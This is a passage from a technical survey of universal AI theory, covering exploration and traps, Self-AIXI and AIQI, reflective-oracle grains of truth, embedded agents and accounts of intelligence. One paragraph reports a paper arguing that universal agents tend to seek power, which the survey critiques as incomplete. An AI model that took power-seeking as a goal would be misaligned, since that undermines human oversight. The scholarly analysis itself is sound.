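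The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring and some computable policy, followed from that situation for a fixed number of steps, causes the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

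Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal robot works near a cliff and has driven along the edge 50 times without gaining anything. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the robot has seen but gives a reward of 1 forever after the 51st drive. If the robot never makes that drive, its history is the same in both environments. In the second one, the optimal value is 1 whenever the robot stands at the edge, but the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin because of the No Heaven Assumption. The gap between the two values then fails to close in a computable environment, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The robot must therefore make the 51st drive, and by the same argument the 52nd and every later one.

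This covers a course of action with a single step. For longer ones, Cohen and colleagues argue by induction. An agent that completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often is one step away from the imagined reward each time, so it must also take the last step infinitely often. If each drive carries a 1 per cent risk of going over the edge, the robot has about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 drives and zero probability of surviving infinitely many.

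The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it covers only dangers that the agent can reach from situations with a positive long-run frequency. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this way even if the No Heaven Assumption is false.

The word "incapacitated" in the title refers to the case where destruction stops being accessible. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its capacity, since even a pen can be used for self-harm. This seems too strong. If someone fences off the cliff, the robot can no longer fall but may still be able to do everything else it could before. The theorem allows for this outcome but gives no reason to expect it, because the agent does nothing to bring it about.

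The theorem also depends on the size of the class of environments. The robot has to keep driving because it cannot rule out an environment that rewards the 51st drive, however little weight it gives to that environment. It could stop if it only had to be optimal in a class without such environments. But the usual way to narrow the class is to assume ergodicity, and Cohen and colleagues object that, in practice, an algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse under another, whereas an algorithm designed for a world where every mistake is reversible can fail completely when one is not.

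### Exploring through a mentor

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. At each step, Mentee either takes the Bayes-optimal action or lets the mentor choose. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy from the mentor's next steps. As with Inq, the prior has finite entropy, so Mentee has only a finite amount to learn.

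If the effective horizon is bounded and the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and Mentee's value eventually is at least as high as the mentor's, up to an error that vanishes. The proof uses the chain of comparisons that fails for AIXI, with the mentor's policy in place of the optimal one:

V(mentor, μ, h) ≈ V(mentor, ξ, h) ≤ V(Mentee, ξ, h) ≈ V(Mentee, μ, h)

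The first link holds because Mentee has watched the mentor until further watching would teach it almost nothing, whereas AIXI has no comparable evidence about the optimal policy.

This guarantee doesn't count the loss from traps Mentee has already entered, because both values start from Mentee's history. Suppose the mentor never opens the locking door, but Mentee gives the rich environment a weight of 0.6. Mentee then values opening the door at 0.6, so it goes through when it acts for itself. If the environment is the empty one, Mentee gets nothing from then on. The mentor would also get nothing from that position, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee may destroy itself while exploiting what it believes, and claim only that its exploration is as safe as its mentor.

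Mentee was tested in 10-by-10 gridworlds where about a fifth of the tiles were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into a trap. But only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew the traps, so the comparison shows the value of that knowledge as much as that of Mentee's design. The experiment also didn't include a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might have avoided the traps by exploring less.

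### Whether asymptotic optimality is worth wanting

Asymptotic optimality is a good criterion in a recoverable environment. The average reward lost to exploration per step goes to zero, and the choice of prior eventually matters little. In an environment with traps, the exploration needed to meet the criterion can permanently deprive the agent of all the reward it could have earned. The agent can still count as asymptotically optimal after falling into a trap, because the criterion compares its behavior only with the best behavior still available to it.

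Cohen and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. AIXI might decide that the test was not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

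However, AIXI's caution is only as justified as its prior. The agent with a dogmatic prior refuses to pull the better arm of a slot machine because it believes that the arm leads to a trap. Given its prior, this is as prudent as the child's refusal to jump. But the child has seen things fall, while the agent's belief comes from the choice of a universal machine. Neither can learn from its own experience whether its belief is sound without jumping or pulling the arm. An agent that tests everything gives up well-founded caution along with unfounded caution.

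In a world with traps, whether a risk is worth taking depends on how likely the bad outcome is, so a criterion that ignores the prior cannot be used to distinguish good risks from bad ones. Some of the missing information can come from outside the agent, either from a mentor's example or from a simulator in which the agent can fail without harm. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The parents make the environment nearly ergodic for a few years, and by the end the child should know which of the remaining dangers to avoid.

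## Choosing actions without planning

AIXI searches through every possible future before it acts. Several later agents skip this search and instead predict their own behaviour, or the reward that will follow each action, and take the action with the best forecast. This saves computation, but such an agent can be sure of acting well only if it also tries actions it expects to be worse.

### What exact planning costs

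Solomonoff's forecasts are limit computable, meaning that a program that runs forever can approach the right values. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's actions, as Hutter originally defined them, are not limit computable.

Exact planning is harder than prediction because two actions may have equal values. Suppose both doors are worth exactly 0.5 and a program approximates the two values. At one stage it may estimate 0.5001 for the left door and 0.4999 for the right, and at the next stage the reverse. The door that looks better can keep changing forever, because no finite calculation shows that the values are equal.

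An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem. It can keep its current choice until the other door looks better by more than 0.01. Once the approximations are accurate enough, the program changes its choice at most once more, and the door it settles on is at most 0.01 worse than the other. Leike and Hutter proved that for every ε > 0 there is a limit-computable agent whose value under ξ is within ε of AIXI's.

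The same difference appears when the agent knows its environment and a program can compute the environment's probabilities. A program can then compute a nearly optimal policy, but the exactly optimal one is in general only limit computable. The lower bound for Leike's corrected version of Hutter's formula is weaker than the one for the original. It rules out a program that computes AIXI's actions exactly, but not one that approximates them.

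### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces AIXI's search with a prediction of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ of environments and adds a mixture ζ of policies. A policy gains weight in ζ when it assigns high probability to the actions the agent takes, so ζ predicts what the agent will do next.

Self-AIXI calculates the value of taking each available action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest value. Unlike AIXI, which also maximizes over every future action, Self-AIXI maximizes only over the present action and averages over later ones.

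Suppose the agent knows that the left door gives a reward of 0.5 and the right door 1, and ζ predicts that the agent will open each door half the time. With γ = 0.9, opening the left door now is worth 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725, and opening the right door is worth 0.775. The agent therefore opens the right door, which shifts ζ towards policies that favour that door. As this repeats, the predicted value rises towards 1. The best single action is never worse than the average action under ζ, so each step improves a little on the predicted behaviour, and ζ then updates to predict the improved behaviour.

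Catt and colleagues set out to prove that these improvements lead to AIXI, in the sense that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from the highest value under ξ goes to zero. They assume that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy and that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". The second assumption means that the expected shortfall after the worst available action is at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall after the worst action can be at most about 11 per cent larger than after the action taken.

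Changing the right door's rewards shows why the proof needs this second assumption. The left door still gives 0.5. The right door now gives 0 the first time the agent opens it and 1 on each consecutive opening after that. Always opening the right door is worth 0.9, and the agent knows all this. So far it has opened only the left door. ζ gives a weight of 0.9 to a policy that always goes back to the left door, and 0.1 to Self-AIXI's own policy, which would keep opening the right door after opening it once.

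Opening the right door is worth 0.45 under the first policy and 0.9 under the second, for a weighted average of 0.495. The left door is worth 0.5, so the agent opens it. Both policies predicted this action, so their weights stay the same and the agent opens the left door forever. Its model of the environment is correct and it predicts its own actions perfectly. It is wrong only about what it would do after opening the right door, which it never opens. The assumption narrowly excludes this case, because the predicted behaviour falls short by 0.4 after the left door and by 0.45 after the right one, which is 12.5 per cent more.

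Catt and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that Self-AIXI satisfies the assumption except in some exotic classes. Their main theorem and claim that Self-AIXI reaches maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence depend on this assumption. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, follow the computer scientist Cole Wyeth in calling the proof's assumptions unjustified. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two, but these results do not test the assumption for the full agent. Even if the assumption holds, Self-AIXI converges only to AIXI, which may explore too little.

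*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) uses this convergence to argue that universal agents maximize empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions have on its future, and therefore tend to seek power. The paper takes the convergence of Self-AIXI from Catt and colleagues without mentioning the off-policy assumption. It infers from this convergence that the divergence between the optimal policy and ζ goes to zero. The divergence does not go to zero in the example above, because ζ predicts the left door and the optimal policy opens the right one.

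The argument seems incomplete even if Self-AIXI converges. In Hayashi and Takahashi's formula, variational empowerment is empowerment minus the divergence. Reducing the divergence to zero removes that term, but it gives the agent no reason to seek situations in which empowerment is large.

### Predicting the return of each action

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment to calculate the value of an action. Kim and Lee designed an agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), that predicts this value directly. Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

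AIQI predicts returns, where the return of a step is the discounted reward from that step onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It counts only the first H rewards and rounds the result down to one of M equally spaced levels. Its mixture consists of return-predictors, which give a probability for each level after any history and action.

At each step, AIQI computes the expected return of every action. It takes the action with the highest expected return with probability 1 − τ and a random action with probability τ. It does not simulate possible futures. It predicts returns assuming that it will follow its current policy afterwards, so it improves on that policy one action at a time, as Self-AIXI does.

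Returns become available only after a delay. With H = 66, an agent about to act at step 1,000 knows the returns for steps up to 934 but not for the last 65 steps. It therefore can't give its predictor a sequence in which every past action is followed by its return.

Kim and Lee solve this by using N predictors in rotation. Each one receives the whole history of actions and percepts, but returns only for every Nth step. With N = 104, the predictor for step 1,000 receives the returns of steps 896, 792, 688 and so on. The return of step 896 was complete at step 961. At step 1,001, another predictor uses the returns of steps 897, 793, 689 and earlier steps at the same interval. After a million steps, each predictor has learned from only about 9,600 returns.

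N = 66 would be enough for choosing actions. The proof needs the other 38 steps because it also considers the forecasts AIQI would make after imagined courses of action. At step 1,000, for example, the predictor for step 1,038 uses only returns from step 934 and earlier, which the agent already knows, so its forecast is well defined after any imagined 38 steps.

### From accurate forecasts to good actions

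The proof starts like the one for on-policy value convergence. It assumes that the mixture contains the true return-predictor, which gives the actual probability of each return when AIQI follows its own policy in the true environment. Because the mixture dominates this predictor, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that AIQI's forecasts merge with the true probabilities along its own history.

To draw conclusions about other policies, the proof uses random exploration. AIQI takes every action with probability at least τ/|A| at every step, where |A| is the number of actions, so it carries out any given plan of k actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^k. If its forecasts have an average error of at most b over its own possible futures, their average error when it follows such a plan is at most

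b · (|A|/τ)^k

With two actions and τ = 0.001, the factor is 2,000 for one action and about 5 × 10¹²⁸ for 39 actions. Because b goes to zero and the factor is fixed, the forecasts eventually become accurate for all plans of this length. The proof for Thompson sampling uses a similar factor. Kim and Lee give no bound on how long AIQI takes, and the factor is so large that the proof probably could not give a useful one.

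Accurate forecasts make AIQI nearly one-step optimal, meaning it could gain little by changing one action and then behaving as usual. The possible gain is at most twice the error of its estimates plus 2τ. The error is doubled because AIQI may underrate the best action and overrate the one it takes, and the 2τ accounts for its random actions.

To get from single actions to whole policies, write Δ(h) for the gap between the best possible value and AIQI's value after the history h, and δ(h) for the gain available from changing one action. Kim and Lee prove that

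Δ(h) ≤ δ(h) + γ · E(Δ(h′))

where h′ is h followed by one more action and percept. The action is the one for which optimal behaviour afterwards would improve most on AIQI's usual behaviour. Applying the inequality again to Δ(h′), and so on for L steps, gives

Δ(h) ≤ E(δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γ^(L−1)δ_(L−1)) + γ^L

where δ₁ is the one-step gain after one such action, δ₂ the gain after two, and so on. AIQI might hardly ever choose these actions deliberately, but random exploration has made its forecasts accurate there too. The gap that remains after L steps is at most 1, and discounting reduces it to γ^L. Catt and colleagues' proof instead needed an assumption about how this gap behaves after actions the agent does not take.

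In the example where Self-AIXI fails, an AIQI agent that prefers the left door opens the right one by chance about once in 2,000 steps, and twice in a row about once in 4 million. The second opening gives a reward of 1, so AIQI eventually learns to open the right door again after opening it once. This raises the return of a first opening from about 0.45 to about 0.9, which is more than the left door's 0.5, so AIQI then starts opening the right door deliberately.

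Kim and Lee use the same method to repair Self-AIXI. If the agent also picks a random action with probability τ, and its mixtures contain the true environment and its own policy, it becomes nearly optimal without the disputed assumption. How close it gets to optimal depends on τ.

### The guarantee for ε = 0.1

For any ε > 0 and suitable parameters, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Kim and Lee's theorem requires the following:

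- The exploration probability τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10 = 0.001.
- The number of return levels M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) = 1,000.
- The horizon H leaves out at most 0.001 of the discount weight. This takes 66 steps, since 0.9⁶⁶ is about 0.00096.
- The period N is at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ, which is about 103.1, so N is at least 104.

With H = 66 and N = 104, the chain of inequalities covers L = N − H + 1 = 39 steps. The discount factors in the chain add up to less than 10, and an error of 0.001 in the estimates counts twice at each step, so it adds at most 2 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.02 to the gap. The whole allowance of 0.1 divides as follows:

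| Source of the gap | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| What remains after 39 steps | 0.02 |
| Rounding returns to 1,000 levels | 0.02 |
| Leaving out rewards after 66 steps | 0.02 |
| Random actions | 0.02 |
| Remaining error of the return-predictors | 0.02, once AIQI has learned enough |

For ε = 0.01, the requirements become τ = 0.0001 or less, at least 10,000 levels, a horizon of 88 and a period of at least 147. The gap need not close completely for any fixed parameters, because AIQI never stops taking random actions. In the rich environment with τ = 0.001, AIQI keeps opening the left door about once every 2,000 steps. Inq's gap goes to zero when the horizon is bounded, but Inq uses a model of its environment. Kim and Lee conclude that asymptotic optimality does not require an explicit model.

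Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out a guarantee like AIQI's for deterministic agents when ε is below 1/4, but it does not apply to AIQI, because AIQI randomizes. AIQI takes its random actions regardless of danger. At the door that locks behind the agent, it goes through with probability at least 0.0005 per step, whatever it expects to find on the other side. The chance that it is still outside after 10,000 steps is below 1 per cent.

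AIQI also eventually comes within ε of the highest value under any mixture of the environments for which the guarantee holds. AIXI has the highest value under its mixture from the start, yet may still miss a much better policy in the true environment. These results are compatible because AIQI's result covers only the histories that AIQI produces. In those histories, AIQI has already taken random actions that test alternatives AIXI might have considered not worth testing.

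Kim and Lee compared a computable version of AIQI with an approximation of AIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, simplified poker and a 4-by-4 grid, with eight runs for each. For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward in all three. AIQI does not search through futures, so it chooses each action much faster and can take many more steps in that time. With orders of magnitude more computation, the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance. The theorem does not cover the tested version of AIQI, which had at most 13 return levels and set N equal to H.

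### Learning from another policy's data

AIQI's guarantee holds only if AIQI itself chooses the actions it learns from. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail when another policy chooses those actions, even in an environment where AIXI succeeds.

In a simple case of the counterexample, each episode has two steps, with a reward only at the end. Taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, taking it only on the first step gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. After taking action 1 first, the policy that produces the data takes it again only 15 per cent of the time.

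From this data, AIQI correctly learns that episodes starting with action 1 end with an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0.3 for the others. If AIQI then takes over choosing the actions, it avoids starting an episode with action 1 except when it explores, so it earns about 0.3 per episode instead of 1. AIXI can use the same data to learn what each pair of actions leads to, and its planner then chooses action 1 twice, in line with the self-optimizing theorem. AIQI has learned only the value of an action when the other policy chooses what comes next.

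### Predictors that contain their own agent

AIQI's proof assumes a grain of truth, which here means that its mixture contains the true return-predictor. This assumption is circular because the true returns depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixture that has to contain their predictor. Self-AIXI has the same problem because its policy mixture has to contain its own policy. AIXI does not predict its own actions, so it avoids the problem in a computable environment. But an environment that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so the first AIXI's mixture may not include it.

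*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device for predicting programs with random outputs. A program can query the oracle to check whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that given program also queries the oracle.

An oracle can answer queries about programs that call it if it may answer at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose a program queries whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

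Given a fixed oracle of this kind, AIQI's mixture can include every return-predictor whose probabilities a program with access to the oracle can estimate. If such a program can also estimate the environment's probabilities, then one can estimate the probabilities of AIQI's actions and returns, so the mixture contains the true return-predictor. AIQI must be able to choose randomly between equally good actions, because the oracle may answer randomly when their values are equal.

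*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further and constructs a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. All its results are limit computable, so a program can approximate these agents in the limit, as it can approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

The method also applies to several agents that learn about each other. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to such an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues proved the same for Bayesian agents that know the rules of a repeated game and need to learn only about the other players. Their result for unknown games uses Thompson sampling. AIQI agents also converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth about the environment that the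 others create for it.

### Agents that are part of what they predict

An embedded agent, unlike AIXI, treats itself as part of the world it predicts. One way to build such an agent is to have a universal predictor forecast its actions as well as its percepts, but this does not guarantee a good agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved that a variant of AIXI built this way can fail in ways that critics had attributed to AIXI as a model of embedded agents.

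*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader theory of such agents. The agents assign probabilities to whole "universes", each of which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. To choose actions, an agent can plan with these forecasts or improve on its own predicted behaviour, as Self-AIXI does. The universal version considers all computable universes, gives simpler ones more weight, and uses a construction based on reflective oracles to secure a grain of truth. Its forecasts then converge to the true probabilities even while other agents are learning.

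Because the agent predicts actions and percepts together, its own action can be evidence about what another agent will do. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting brings more whatever the other copy does. But an agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to its copy making the same choice expects 0.54 from cooperating and 0.37 from defecting, so it cooperates. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning.

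Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs follow from Occam's razor, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That information may be too little to make the agent cooperate.

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then within ε of the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including those about itself and about how its behaviour relates to that of others. This is weaker than being within ε of the best response to the true universe, because the agent's beliefs about actions it doesn't take may be wrong.

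Suppose the two copies care only about the next reward and have always defected. Each is now certain that when it defects, the other does too, so it expects a reward of 0.3 from defecting. Each also believes that if it cooperated, the other would cooperate with probability 0.4, so it expects only 0.24 from cooperating. Both therefore keep defecting and correctly predict every outcome. If they are exact copies that always choose alike, cooperating would have given each 0.6.

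## Accounts of where an agent's generality comes from

AIXI, Thompson sampling, Inq and AIQI all count as general agents because each can act in any environment in a very large class. Researchers agree less about what makes such an agent general. Hutter has stressed the predictor. Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on the reward an agent earns across environments, while the computer scientist François Chollet looks at how efficiently an agent learns.

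### Compression

Hutter has long argued that the ability to compress well is closely related to the ability to act intelligently. For this reason, he has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a file of Wikipedia text.

Any predictor can be used as a compressor by giving each symbol a code of about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to that symbol. A symbol with predicted probability ½ takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, so a thousand symbols predicted at 0.9 take about 152 bits. Because of dominance, the code based on ξ is at most K(μ) bits longer than a code based on the true source μ, however long the sequence is.

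In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, extend this view to large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. They describe this training as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, and they cite Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that a predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They would still add explicit planning to turn the predictor into a general agent, but they leave open how far models trained with rewards already learn to make decisions without it.

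Self-AIXI and AIQI only partly support the compression view. Both replace the search through possible futures with a forecast. But Self-AIXI can keep choosing the worse of two doors forever while correctly predicting everything that happens, and AIQI's guarantee depends on random actions it takes regardless of its forecasts.

### Reward across environments

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is a weighted average of an agent's value over all computable environments. The definition does not involve prediction, so an agent may achieve its score by any mechanism. Because the weights are part of the definition, calling an agent intelligent in this sense is partly a judgment about which environments matter.

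Genewein and colleagues use the measure as a figurative scale. Human-level artificial general intelligence, which they define roughly as the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks, lies somewhere along it. Superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, lies further up. AIXI is at the upper end, but only for expected reward under its own prior.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, a fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method together. A model that has already been trained should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialized method may win on a particular benchmark, but they claim that AIXI must eventually overtake it as the set of tasks becomes broader. This is true if the broader set approaches the weighting in AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter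 showed that the same AIXI can score close to 0 under the weights of another universal machine, so each machine has its own upper bound and its own highest-scoring agent.

One could object that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the tasks to those of human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer restriction is to choose a universal machine that favours the relevant tasks. They concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. Such data would correct many bad priors, but not a dogmatic prior under which punishments begin only after training.

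### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization.

His formal version measures all of these by program length. For a given task, P is the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains at the start, and E is the amount of relevant information it receives during training, on the same scale. The generalization difficulty G is the share of the solution that the shortest program for the training examples does not supply. The system's score on the task is proportional to G/(P + E), and the overall score is an average over tasks, weighted by how much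 the evaluator values each.

Suppose G is 0.5. A system with P = 0.9 and E = 0.1 scores 0.5, while one that reaches the same skill with P = 0.1 and E = 0.3 scores 1.25. The two systems would look the same if we measured only reward.

Chollet's measure also depends on the choice of universal machine, because it is built from program lengths. Under the invariance theorem, changing the machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, but for short solutions that constant can be larger than the lengths themselves. The measure also requires weighting the tasks, a choice Chollet makes openly. He argues that a test needs a stated range of tasks, and he built his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, from coloured-grid puzzles that presuppose only elementary human knowledge of things like objects, counting and geometry.

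### The same predictor with one thing changed

At the slot machine, the dogmatic prior keeps AIXI at the left arm, which pays 0.5, although the right arm pays 0.9, without making the agent's forecasts any worse. For a history of left pulls, the dogmatic mixture gives the percepts 0.505 times the probability that the ordinary mixture ξ gives them. Its code for them is therefore less than 1 bit longer, whether after ten pulls or a million, so a measure of compression would barely distinguish this agent from one that uses ξ.

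Legg and Hutter's measure reflects the dogmatic agent's failure if the examiner uses ordinary weights, but reverses the ranking if the examiner's weights are dogmatic too. Chollet's account also counts against the dogmatic agent, because the agent never acquires the skill of pulling the better arm. A dogmatic prior for the policy "always pull the right arm" produces an agent that earns 0.9 from the first pull without having learned anything. The reward doesn't reveal this lack of learning, but Chollet would attribute the policy to the agent's priors.

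Suppose the weights stay fixed and only the rule for exploring changes. For the impatient agent at the two doors, always opening the left door was worth 0.5 on average and trying the right door once was worth 0.49. An agent that tries the right door ends up at the best door in both environments, while one that never tries it does so in only one. Yet the agent that never tries it has the higher weighted average. This is a strange result for a measure of success "in a wide range of environments", although a more patient discount function would reverse it in this small example.

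Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI handles exploration implicitly and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. Here the Bayes-optimal agent never explores, even though it is far from certain. By Orseau's theorem, every universal prior with a computable discount function leads to some premature end to exploration of this kind.

Chollet's account favours the agent that tries the right door, since it gains the skill it lacked from a single experience. But his puzzles come with examples already chosen, so they do not test whether a system would seek them out. His formula also measures experience in bits and does not account for danger. If the right door locks behind the agent, the formula counts only one step's worth of information, even though the agent may lose all future reward.

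Finally, much of an agent's apparent generality comes from environments in which mistakes do no lasting harm. When actions do not influence the data, as when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a good predictor and a one-step choice are enough, and the compression account is nearly right. In finite ergodic Markov decision processes, a Bayes-optimal agent becomes optimal without any added incentive to explore, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. If the class also includes environments with traps, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.

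Kim and Lee also point out that general environments include ones that never stop changing, where a real system would have to keep learning without forgetting what it already knew. This difficulty never arises in the theory, which assumes a perfect Bayesian learner with a broad prior. The theorems therefore assume the good prediction that the compression account sets out to explain.

### Probability that the mixture leaves unassigned

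An agent whose predictor, weights, exploration rule and class are all fixed still needs a value for each possible future before it can choose an action. For AIXI, this value is unclear wherever ξ's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. The sum falls short because some of the programs behind ξ stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that the usual reading, as a chance of death, is equivalent to a chance of moving to a state where every reward is 0 forever. The zero point of the reward scale therefore matters. If one subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, their order stays the same, but death becomes the best possible outcome for the agent.

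Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance, because a program that stops producing output has only stopped forecasting, and anything might follow. The mixture then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability, and a pessimistic agent judges a policy by its lowest expected value over that set.

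The two readings can lead to different actions. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, half of the probability is missing. These rewards lie outside the usual scale from 0 to 1. With discount weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1.

If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent can still count on the environment's minimum reward of 1 at every step, plus a further 1 at each step for as long as the forecasts continue, so the value is 1 + (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the second value is higher than the first, but the difference is large enough to reverse the choice. A third possibility, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the programs that have stopped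 and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agents in the first two rows use the same mixture and make the same predictions. They differ only in the value they assign to the missing probability, so no percept could show that one of them had the wrong probabilities.

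Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value equals the standard one when rewards are never negative and can be 0. The worst possible future then brings a reward of 0 forever, the same as death. AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 therefore fits either the death reading or the ignorance reading, provided that its ignorance is pessimistic. They see nothing in the ignorance reading itself that requires pessimism.

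AIXI can also be extended to goals other than reward by assigning a utility to each whole history. This works if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, with no discounting. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is optimal even if the agent knows the environment completely.

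### Whether capable action requires prediction

The converse question is whether an agent could act well without predicting. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned how its environment works. This contrasts with the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour can arise without any internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model.

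The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent sees the state. Every state is reachable from every other, so there are no traps. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

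The agent follows a deterministic policy and need not be optimal. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can put goals to the agent and observe its choices can compute such an estimate, with an error of at most

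√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the depth is 101, the bound is about 0.005, nearly five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that opening a door lights a red lamp with probability 0.3 and a blue one otherwise. The agent must open the door ten times and choose between two goals, "red at most r times" and "red more than r times". Each goal requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice. For r = 2, the first goal succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with 0.62. For r = 3, the figures are 0.65 and 0.35. An optimal agent therefore switches from the second goal to the first at r = 3, and an observer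 can infer that red comes up about three times in ten. An agent with δ above 0 may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on data from random behaviour, using longer runs to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals that the agents could handle on average. This result is encouraging, but the environments were small.

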